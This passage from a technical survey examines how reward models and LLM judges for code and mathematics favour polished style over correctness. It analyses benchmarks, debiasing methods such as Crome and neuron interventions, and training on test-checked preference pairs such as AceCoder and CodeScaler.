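| RISE-Judge-7B | 16 | 40 | 96 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16 | 24 | 48 | 20 | 10 |

The five figures for Claude Opus 4.5 average 56%, but the overall figure is 59.8%. The two are consistent if the overall figure excludes 16 pairs, and the same is true for GPT-5.2, so a few missing replies may explain the difference.

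The last three models before DeepSeek-Prover were trained to judge answers. They score almost perfectly on the Python pairs, where they only need to detect the wrong language, and this inflates their totals. Without those pairs, CompassJudger-14B falls from 35% to 19%, which is below the level of guessing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B can write valid Lean proofs but is poor at recognising them, which Ulusan and colleagues attribute to its training on correct proofs alone.

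The pairs with one small change are the cleanest test of error detection, because the two proofs share nearly all their text. No model in the full breakdown scored above 46% on them. The commented proofs would be the cleanest test of attraction to style if the benchmark also included the same invalid proofs without comments. None of the models in the table did worse on commented proofs than on proofs with one small change, so there is no sign that the comments lowered their accuracy. However, the underlying mistakes differ, and some may be easier to find.

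Authorship confounds the results on the long proofs, as it did in the mathematics part of RewardBench. Claude wrote the long proofs from scratch, while DeepSeek-Prover wrote the valid ones. Two of the trained judges scored 0% and 2%, which looks like the strongest evidence of a style effect, but they may have preferred either the length or some other trait of Claude's proofs.

### Proofs that look complete

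Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) asked experts to grade 435 proofs from three reasoning models on the International Mathematical Olympiad's 0–7 scale. They then built ProofGrader, an LLM judge that gives OpenAI's o3 the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines five separate grades.

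ProofGrader's grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It over-credited 10.8% of the proofs by more than one point and under-credited 12.2%, so it was not generally lenient. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of its worst disagreements with the experts. Some of the over-credited proofs had a false central claim, but their sections and lemmas closely matched the marking scheme.

One over-credited proof, for a problem from the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad, begins with several correct manipulations. It then rewrites a key condition incorrectly and wrongly concludes that a range of pairs (a, b) always satisfies it. In other cases, ProofGrader treated a false claim as a true one that merely lacked justification. Some under-credited proofs began with a failed attempt and then restarted with a valid argument. The experts graded the final argument, whereas ProofGrader also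 took off points for the abandoned one.

The judge, o3, did worse when given only the problem and the proof, grading 0.92 points too high on average. It gave 7 points to a proof for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition, but only 1 point when it also had the reference solution and marking scheme, because it then found an inequality that fails for some values. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs whose grades changed most between the two conditions and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a basic logical error.

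They take this as evidence that the aids help a judge tell fluent writing from correct mathematics. But they don't report how many of the other proofs were equally sophisticated, and proofs from leading reasoning models usually are.

The grades are also consistent with o3 failing to understand some of the proofs. Without the aids, it gave weak proofs 1.7 points more on average than it did with them, and strong proofs 0.8 points less. A grader that gives a middling grade when it can't follow a proof will produce this pattern whatever the style. The over-grading was also large, at 1.4 points, on problems that o3 could not solve well itself. Both results suggest that o3 often failed to find the error, which is a different fault from favouring good presentation.

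### Separating missed errors from attraction to style

In the RM-Bench calculation, a scorer that misses errors has a small correctness weight and does little better than guessing. A scorer that gives higher scores to a particular style has a large style weight and does worse than guessing when the flawed solution has that style.

The pairwise test of Ulusan and colleagues can help distinguish a judge that sees no difference between two proofs from one that consistently prefers the wrong proof. A judge that sees no difference tends to change its choice when the proofs swap places. Subtracting the number of pairs a model got right in both orders from the number on which it chose the same proof both times gives the number it got wrong both times.

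| Model | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8 | 5.1 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7 | 11.6 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4 | 4.7 | 85.9 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4 | 34.0 | 21.6 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 35.2 | 40.8 | 24.0 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 32.0 | 40.4 | 27.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 rarely made the same wrong choice in both orders. Most of its failures occurred in only one order, so it mainly missed errors. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly always chose whichever proof came first. CompassJudger-14B got every Python pair right, so all its consistent mistakes were among the other 200 pairs, where it chose the invalid proof in both orders in 51% of cases and the valid one in 19%. It favored some feature of the invalid proofs, whether their length, their comments or Claude's way of writing Lean.

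The other studies mostly test one fault at a time. The step labels in PRMBench and the altered numbers in the tests by Xu and colleagues and by Tiwari and colleagues measure missed errors. Only the four rewording edits isolate style, and they had almost no effect on two process reward models. The over-credited proofs in Ma and colleagues' study combine a polished form with a real error, so it is unclear which was responsible.

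*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tests attraction more directly by adding persuasive language to mathematics solutions without making them more correct. Across six sets of problems, all 14 LLM judges were susceptible and often raised their scores for wrong solutions. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. These judges read instructions and wrote verdicts. A process reward model might respond less, as it did to rewording, but a sentence asserting that the answer is correct is a stronger edit than any of the four that Tiwari and colleagues tried.

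## Where the preference for style comes from, and corrections aimed at it

Researchers have traced a scorer's preference for rich presentation to the training labels, to dataset quirks that the scorer memorises, to text written by particular language models, and to the formula that produces the score. Most of their evidence comes from general chat, so applying it to code and mathematics takes some inference.

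### Imbalances in the labels

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) studied the preference pairs used to train the Skywork reward models, and four reward models trained on those pairs. It covered five features of chat answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer had them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it.

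The researchers then used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make 100 pairs of answers for each feature. One answer in each pair had more of the feature, and little else differed. Skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the answer with more of the feature, was 89.5% for lists and 60.1% for length. Miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of human annotators, averaged 39.4%, with about 15% for lists and more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness. On average, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

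Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the labels into much stronger preferences. Skew alone can't show this, because it measures how often an answer wins and not by how much. If a feature such as jargon appears in the chosen answer 54.4% of the time, the best bonus for it is log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points. This bonus barely improves the fit to the labels, lowering the average loss on those pairs from 0.693 to 0.689. But a scorer that adds 0.18 points for jargon will prefer the jargon version in every matched pair, because the two answers don't differ in any other way. A skew of 100% could therefore come from a scorer that learned the labels accurately.

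Changing the data gives more direct evidence. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. Miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. So training pairs can weaken a reward model's preference for style, but this doesn't prove that the original pairs created it, since some of it may come from the underlying language model.

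Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models' preferences already matched people's fairly well. The new pairs make this kind of overcorrection likely. The answer with the feature is always the rejected one, and it was the worse answer even before GPT-4o edited it, so a scorer can fit the pairs by learning to penalize the feature, which would be another shortcut.

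### What a scorer memorises

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the correct function was the longer one in 90, and the ten exceptions pushed the scorer towards something better than length. A scorer can also reduce its loss by memorising the ten. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found signs of this in two collections of human preferences. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of each collection, arranged so that every pair was present in 20 subsets and absent from five. Their measure is

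`memorisation = E[P | pair in training data] − E[P | pair held out]`,

where P is the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. A pair with an average P of 0.95 when present and 0.40 when absent has a memorisation score of 0.55. The model gets it right only because it has trained on it.

The researchers then looked for features of the pairs that predict these values. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each answer. The reward model isn't given that information, so it must infer something like it from the writing. It favoured the language models that people tended to favour. When a person preferred the answer from a less popular model, the reward model did much worse on that pair if it hadn't been trained on it. It also favoured longer or more complex answers and had to memorise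 the exceptions, including some where the preferred answer was a single word.

A shortcut based on authorship would be a serious fault in code and mathematics. Suppose most correct solutions in a dataset come from a strong language model and most wrong ones from a weak model. A scorer that relies on recognising the strong model's writing will rank new pairs from the same two sources well, but it will fail when the strong model makes a mistake. Authorship will also be of little help when the scorer is used to train a policy, because all the answers then come from that policy.

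Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes. The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair has only five held-out measurements. Both collections consist of conversations, so the study doesn't measure how often a scorer memorises exceptions when program tests supply the labels.

### Familiar writing

A scorer could also favour text that resembles the output of a language model it knows well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with five reward models and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For an answer y to a prompt x, they measured how predictable the text is to language model m, adjusted for length:

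`s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)`.

They then subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other language models. A positive result means the answer is more predictable under m than under the others, a rough sign that the answer is in m's style.

Over 4,800 chat answers, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, depending on the reward model. For some pairings of a reward model with a language model, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. Squaring these correlations suggests that familiarity with a particular style accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and roughly 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

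Even these small figures may overstate the effect of style, because the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. The answers came from 24 language models of varying ability, and text to which a strong model assigns unusually high probability may also be better. The subtraction also removes general fluency, so the result doesn't test the broader claim that reward models favour anything that reads well. A stricter test for mathematics would be to rewrite one correct solution in the styles of two language models, check that both versions keep every step, and compare their scores.

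### The form of the scorer

Two reward models can share a language model, a dataset and a loss and still depend on wording to different degrees. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare the usual kind, which they call explicit, with an implicit kind:

`explicit: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)`

`implicit: r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]`

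Here h is the internal state at the end of the answer, and u is the scoring layer. The implicit model has no scoring layer. Its score depends on how much more probable the answer is under the trained language model π than under a reference model π_ref, which is usually the same model before training, and β sets the scale. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, uses this second formula.

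After a single training step, an explicit model gives a new answer a higher score if the model's internal state for that answer is more like its state for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. Two wordings of the same idea tend to have similar internal states, so their scores rise together. An implicit model instead makes the particular tokens of the chosen answer more probable. Making "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer can lose reward.

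Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model with fixed internal states stays at 50% accuracy on one-token answers that did not appear in training. In a small experiment, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The explicit models then ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models, which had learned the original sentences too narrowly, ranked only about 2% correctly.

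The next table shows accuracy in more realistic tests, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
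| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The chat results support the theory less clearly than the small experiment does. Explicit models are more accurate on reworded answers, but they were also more accurate on the original answers. Both kinds of model lose about a third of their advantage over guessing when the answers are reworded.

In mathematics, the gap is very large. GPT-4 worded the correct solutions in RewardMATH but the wrong ones in RewardBench. A scorer that treated GPT-4's wording as a sign of correctness would therefore be misled on RewardBench, which is consistent with the implicit models' accuracy falling to chance there. The explicit models can't have relied on that cue, but 98.8% is remarkably high for models of this size, and some other feature that separates right from wrong solutions in both sets may have helped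 them.

After training on chat, the implicit models did ten points better on mathematics and code, though Razin and colleagues don't establish why. Greater dependence on tokens therefore isn't always a disadvantage in these domains. It also can't be the main source of the style preference, since Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit model, had a large style weight on RM-Bench.

### Pairs that change one thing at a time

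If style can serve as a proxy for quality in the preference labels, one remedy is to add training pairs in which it can't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that builds such pairs from an existing preference dataset.

1. A language model reads a question and its two answers and lists five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy or completeness.
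2. It rewrites the better answer to make it worse in one attribute, and the worse answer to make it better in one attribute, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, labelled according to which should now be better.
3. The method puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. Crome drops those it already handles well and keeps those where its predicted probability is more than 0.2 from the target, which is 0.5 for a tie.
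5. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones, about 3.5 times as many pairs as before.

Step 5 uses a combined loss. If d is the difference between the two scores, it is

`loss = Σ_preferences [−log σ(d)] + λ Σ_ties [−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)]`.

The first sum is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is lowest when the two scores are equal, and the researchers set its weight, λ, to 1. (The paper prints the second sum with a minus sign, which would push tied scores apart, but its text describes the version given here.) The tie term is the same expression that accidentally erased information when annotators with conflicting criteria labeled a pair both ways. Here the researchers use it deliberately to remove a preference.

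The results below are for Bradley–Terry models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the last column covers RewardBench's code and mathematics. RRM is an earlier method that also adds mismatched answers.

| Training method | Held-out pairs from the training dataset | reWordBench | RewardBench | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6 | 61.5 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
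| RRM | 74.8 | 65.7 | 83.5 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 69.8 | 85.5 | 95.7 |

Crome gains nothing on familiar data and over eight points on reWordBench's transformed inputs. A reward model that no longer relied on a shortcut would show this pattern, because the shortcut still works on familiar data. The 4.5-point gain in reasoning is harder to interpret, since RewardBench's mathematics pairs differ in authorship as well as correctness.

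Some of the improvement may also come from the judgment of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that writes the new pairs. The conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) states that the attributes are the ones a language model considers relevant. The researchers had also repeated the experiment with a weaker open model, Gemma 3 27B, using scorers that compare two answers directly. Crome still beat RRM, but its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take its continued lead as evidence that the method itself works. But because the lead shrank by at least half, the quality of the rewrites seems to matter about as much as the method.

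The ties have a more basic limitation. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach a scorer to give credit for bullet points only when the answer is relevant to the question. A polished but wrong program is relevant, so a scorer could satisfy every tie by checking the topic first and still reward polish whenever the topic matches.

The researchers also tried ties between two answers to the same question. In one version, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. The researchers preferred unrelated questions partly because a rewrite meant to change only style may also change content. That objection is weaker for code, where a program can check the rewrite.

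### A bug and a restyling

Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. This is the original answer, which is correct.

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    # Century years follow a separate rule
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Changing 400 to 200 creates a bug while holding style fixed. The name, comment, layout and length stay the same, but the function now wrongly returns `True` for 1800. The original is labeled as the better version. A carelessly written test suite could miss this bug, because the broken version gives the right answer for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

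For the tie, restyle the original.

```python
def f(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

The restyled function has no comment or descriptive names and a different layout, but it behaves the same. Every condition repeats after 400 years, so matching outputs for 400 consecutive years prove that the two functions agree on all whole-number years. Restyling the broken function in the same way gives a second tie, between two wrong programs, which guards against a scorer that ignores style only when the code is right.

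Let the score give a points for correctness and b points for the commented style, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. The pairs then have these effects:

| Comparison | Label | Score difference | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and its buggy copy | Original better | a = 0.3 | Raises a |
| Original and its restyled copy | Tie | b = 0.6 | Moves b towards 0 |
| Restyled correct function and commented buggy one | Correct one better | a − b = −0.3 | Raises a, lowers b, or both |

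The bug pair gives no information about b, and the tie gives none about a, so adding more restyled ties can't train the scorer to treat 200 as wrong. The third comparison is Hard in RM-Bench's sense, but a scorer can satisfy it by making b negative, without assessing whether the code is correct. The one-sided pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used have this weakness. With the tie in the set, a negative b is penalized too.

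A real scorer isn't a sum of two terms, and training on one pair can change how it scores others. Still, the example suggests that ties and other ways of suppressing style should raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy. Only pairs that expose errors should raise Normal accuracy, where the styles match.

### Three corrections from 2026

Some corrections leave the training data alone and alter the scorer as it works. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for individual neurons that track style. They run 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and correlate each neuron's activity at the last token with five quantities: answer length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the overlap in words between question and answer. When the model later scores an answer, they set the most strongly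 correlated neurons to their median values. Two answers x₁ and x₂ are then compared as

`r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)`,

where m* is the fixed activity of those neurons. The aim is to ask what the scores would have been if the answers had been alike in these features.

In one example, a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A long, formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" scores −3.03, slightly above a short, correct answer at −3.05. After the intervention, the long answer drops to −3.13 and the correct one to −3.06, so the correct answer ranks higher. Most of the neurons tied to style were in early layers. This is consistent with the idea that length and formatting are easier for a reward model to detect than correctness, but doesn't prove it.

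The intervention in *One Bias After Another* removes a direction instead of selected neurons. For length, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school problems from GSM8K, kept a correct and an incorrect solution to each, and had it write a wordier version of the correct one. The average lengths were 171, 184 and 477 words. They then averaged the reward model's final internal states for the wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. With p as this direction and h as the internal state for a new answer, the corrected state is

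`h_new = h − (p · h) p`.

The scoring layer then reads `h_new`, from which the part of h that points along p has gone.

In tests before the correction, an older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured wordy solutions, but several newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues, who hadn't expected this bias, suspect that developers had overcorrected for length in the training data. Yet Skywork V2 models, some of which are among those newer models, still favour answers with more detail and Markdown on RM-Bench. Both findings can hold, because adding detail and Markdown isn't the same as padding a solution to nearly three times its length. A correction for length may therefore need to raise scores for some kinds of added length and lower them for others. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both the old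 and the new models.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet change what the reward model learns by reweighting its preference pairs. They set the weights using susceptibilities, which estimate how a model's behaviour would respond to small changes in its training data. Retraining takes more compute than either intervention at scoring time, but the developer doesn't have to find the right neurons or a single direction for each bias.

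### Better at finding errors, or only less drawn to style?

On RM-Bench, better error detection would show up as higher Normal accuracy. The table shows how each correction changed accuracy, in percentage points, with the correctness weight a and style weight b estimated from Easy and Hard accuracy as before. Shinoda and colleagues corrected two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, and compared their method with two simpler ones. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, and a length regression estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that trend.

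| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | a, before → after | b, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, length penalty | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.34 |
| FsfairX, length regression | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | 0.60 → 0.54 | 0.60 → −0.30 |
| FsfairX, neurons | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.62 |
| GRM, length penalty | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.48 |
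| GRM, length regression | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GRM, neurons | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
| Reweighted training pairs | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.67 → 0.23 |

Hard accuracy rises by as much as 30 points, while Normal accuracy changes by at most 1.6. These corrections make a scorer more accurate when style and correctness conflict, but show almost no sign of making it better at finding errors. The length penalty's 1.4-point gain for FsfairX may be a small exception. Even when styles match, one answer can be longer than the other, and a penalty helps if the longer one tends to be wrong.

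With the length regression, FsfairX reaches 80.1% accuracy on Hard, but its Easy accuracy falls to 59.6% and its style weight becomes negative, meaning that it now scores short answers higher. The Hard result alone would therefore overstate the improvement. The same method brings GRM's style weight almost exactly to zero, so the right amount of correction for one model is too much for another.

The neuron intervention avoids such trade-offs mainly because it changes little of the model. Shinoda and colleagues set about 21,000 of GRM's 1.2 million neurons to their medians but only 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million, and they suggest this may explain the slight drop in FsfairX's Hard accuracy. The method's clearest benefits were in chat. When GRM labelled the preference data for training a Llama 3 model, the intervention raised that model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from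 37.5% to 41.9%.

The benefit of lowering the style weight depends on which answers the scorer has to compare. For a scorer with a and b both at 0.6, close to the estimates for FsfairX, the simple model behind these weights predicts that reducing b to zero raises Hard accuracy from 50% to 73%. But Easy accuracy falls from 88% to 73%, so the average over Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons rises only from 70.4% to 72.6%. Raising a to 0.8 and leaving b unchanged would bring the average to 76.2%. If polish is unrelated to correctness among the candidates, a scorer gains more accuracy from learning to find errors than from ignoring polish. Removing the style preference helps more when polished wrong answers are common, as they may become once a policy trains against the score.

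Best-of-N selection in mathematics gives similar results. Fein and colleagues used their five reward models to choose among 64 solutions to each problem in a held-out GSM8K set. Removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The models had little length preference to begin with, and removing nearly all of it did little to improve their selection of correct solutions. The same correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count any loss below five points as acceptable, which is a large allowance compared with the 0.7-point gain on GSM8K.

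There is even less evidence for code. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their augmented pairs on chat questions, opinions and research queries. Fein and colleagues used mathematics, common sense and general knowledge for their main bias tests. The RM-Bench figures for the neuron intervention are averages over code, chat, mathematics and safety. Reweighting has separate results for code, and it barely changed Hard accuracy there. Removing a style preference learned from code may require pairs made from code. Or the scorer may have captured so little about what the programs do that reducing its reliance on style left little else to base a score on.

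## Training on preference pairs checked by tests and answers

Pairs that expose errors are easy to produce in bulk when software can check the answers. A developer samples many answers to each problem, runs code on tests or compares final answers with a known one, and pairs a passing answer with a failing one to the same problem. A problem yields no pairs if all its sampled answers pass or all fail. The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. If the data view is right, this training should make the model better at finding errors, which suppressing style did not do.

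*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to code, using a lenient definition of passing. Other recipes use a stricter definition, a different source of answers, or edited programs instead of sampled ones.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | One model, 16 tries per problem | Passes more than 80% of tests | Passes some tests, but over 40 points fewer than the chosen one |
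| CodeScaler | One policy during its training, 8 tries per problem | Passes every test | Fails at least one test, or solves a different problem |
| AceMath | 14 models | Matches the reference answer | Doesn't match, and ranks low with an existing reward model |
| Aletheia (training set) | One model per group of 2–5 programs | Passes every test | Passes at most half of the tests |
| Themis-CodePreference | Programmers and language models | Often the later or unbroken version of a program | Often the earlier or broken version |

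### How broken a rejected program has to be

Zeng and colleagues had to create their own tests. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 124,000 Python exercises as clear problems and write about 20 tests for each. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote one program per problem. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed and dropped problems with fewer than five tests left. About 87,000 problems and 1.38 million tests remained. This filter ensures only that the tests agree with one program, so a wrong test stays if the program makes the same mistake.

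With s for the share of tests that a program passes, two programs form a pair if

`s_chosen > 0.8`, `s_rejected > 0` and `s_chosen − s_rejected > 0.4`.

Zeng and colleagues required a minimum gap in pass rate between the two programs in each pair to avoid reading too much into small differences. They also left out programs that passed no tests, because many of these had only a small syntax error or a missing package. These rules produced about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 problems.

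The leap-year function with 200 in place of 400 gives the wrong answer for the year 1800. If one of its problem's 16 tests uses that year and the function passes the other 15, its pass rate is 0.94. Under AceCoder's rule, it can be the chosen answer in a pair with a program that passes eight tests, but it can never be a rejected answer, because no program can have a pass rate 0.4 higher. Under CodeScaler's rule, it is a rejected answer and can be paired with the correct function. If no test uses a year like 1800, both rules treat it as correct.

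Results from Aletheia suggest that this difference could matter. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their verifiers on groups in which every wrong program passed at most half of its tests, then tested them on near misses, where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90%. The accuracy of the best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 88.0% on groups like those in training to 66.8% on near misses. Near misses are harder for any scorer, and the researchers trained no verifier on them for comparison, so the easy training groups may not have caused the drop. But the ability to spot badly broken programs carries over only partly to near misses.

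At this size, raising the reasoning limit in training from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increased accuracy on near misses from 54.6% to 66.8%. The training method mattered much less. A method that needs less compute and learns from a fixed set of preference pairs reached 67.6%, and one that learns only from the verifier's correct verdicts reached 65.2%. Finding a near miss seems to require working through the code, which a reward model that returns only a number must do without writing out any steps.

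### Who writes the answers

Mixing answers from different generators, as in AceMath, can teach a reward model to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of problems and a weak one 30%, and a developer pairs their answers at random. When a pair has one answer from each model and only one is correct, the odds that the strong model wrote the correct one are 0.8 × 0.7 to 0.3 × 0.2, or about nine to one. A reward model that only recognised the strong model's writing would rank about 90% of these pairs correctly.

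AceMath takes its rejected solutions from the bottom of an existing reward model's ranking, which favours wrong solutions that a reward model already scores low. This selection tends to miss wrong solutions that score highly, which are the most useful negatives for countering a reward model's bias towards style.

AceCoder and CodeScaler each sample answers from a single model, so the reward model can't use authorship to predict the label. Aletheia samples from several models but never mixes their answers within a group.

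Zhu and colleagues obtained CodeScaler's answers by training Qwen3-8B-Base with execution rewards on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests. They discarded the answers from the first 100 of 250 training steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest. They then added mismatched pairs to about 30% of the data. Adding these pairs lowered the average score for mismatched programs from an already low −6.87 to −14.85. The chance that a program for the right problem outscored a mismatched one rose from 91% to 99%.

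Style does little to predict which program is preferred in the mismatched pairs, because the same policy wrote both programs and the rejected one may correctly solve the different problem it was written for. But, like the ties in Crome, these pairs do little to train a reward model to find bugs.

Themis-CodePreference relies much less on tests of correctness. Of its about 350,000 pairs, Paul and colleagues took 126,586 from GitHub commits and 77,153 from a code search dataset, where the rejected program is a plausible but wrong search result. Another 54,969 pairs contain a program and a copy of it in which a language model has planted a bug. Most of the others concern security, speed or memory use. Fewer than 3,000 come from CodeScaler's data.

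Pairs made from commits or planted bugs have an advantage over pairs of sampled answers because the two programs share most of their text, which makes them closer to a counterfactual pair. These pairs can still contain shortcuts, since a bug fix may add a check and make the code longer, and a planted bug may leave traces of the model that planted it.

### The base model can matter more than the pairs

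Zeng and colleagues tested AceCodeRM-7B by having it choose among 16 programs from Llama 3.1 8B. The selected programs averaged 47.7% on nine coding measures, compared with 40.9% when Llama wrote a single program by always taking the most probable next token. Selecting with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on general preferences, gave only 41.1%. This looks like strong evidence for training on test-checked pairs.

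However, the two reward models start from different language models. AceCodeRM-7B starts from Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on far more code than Llama 3.1. When Zeng and colleagues built a version on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 41.6%, only half a point above the general Skywork model on a similar base. So nearly all of the 6.6-point lead over Skywork disappears when the base models are similar. When the Llama version was used to choose among programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average was 54.0%, slightly below the 55.2% that Qwen achieved with one program.

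Test quality had a smaller effect. Training on pairs from unfiltered tests lowered the average from 47.7% to 45.2% for Llama's programs and from 57.6% to 56.6% for Qwen's. Checked labels can identify which program works, but a reward model can learn why only if it has enough knowledge of code.

CodeScaler provides a cleaner comparison because any difference between it and the Skywork V2 model it started from comes from the extra training on pairs.

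### CodeScaler as a training reward

Zeng and colleagues also trained policies on AceCodeRM-7B's scores, but test results worked better as a reward for two of their three starting models. Zhu and colleagues wanted a learned score that could match the tests, so they added a syntax check and a score conversion as safeguards.

The syntax check accepts an answer only if it contains a single code block and Python can parse the code, which doesn't involve running it. Any other answer gets a reward of 0. For the rest, they convert the score z with

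`reward = ln(1 + e^z)`.

The converted score is always above 0, and high scores barely change. A score of 4 becomes 4.02, while a score of −2 becomes 0.13. Without this reward shaping, a valid program with a score of −2 would receive a lower reward than code that doesn't parse, and training would push the policy towards broken syntax. But the conversion also shrinks the differences between poor programs. Scores of −2 and −5 differ by 3 before the conversion and by 0.12 after it.

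The next table shows the percentage of correct programs after training on DeepCoder problems, averaged over four benchmarks (LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces).

| Reward in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Execution (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0) | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| Skywork V2, 8B, with syntax check and shaping | 32.00 | – |
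| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler-8B, with syntax check and shaping | 38.56 | 43.35 |

For the 8-billion-parameter policy, CodeScaler beats the original Skywork model by 9.2 points. The syntax check and shaping account for 2.7 points of this and the new pairs for 6.6 (the sum is off by 0.1 because of rounding). The pairs mattered most on CodeForces, where the syntax check and shaping raised accuracy from 8.0% to 10.0% and adding the pairs raised it to 19.6%. Zhu and colleagues did not test the new pairs without the syntax check and shaping, so the split might have been different if they had added the pairs first.

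The comparison with AceCodeRM-7B is less fair. The Skywork run in the main comparison had neither safeguard, and the AceCodeRM run presumably didn't either. If the safeguards had raised AceCodeRM's result by the same 2.7 points, CodeScaler's lead would be 2.7 points instead of 5.4. CodeScaler and AceCodeRM also have different base models, so the pairs alone may not explain even the smaller lead.

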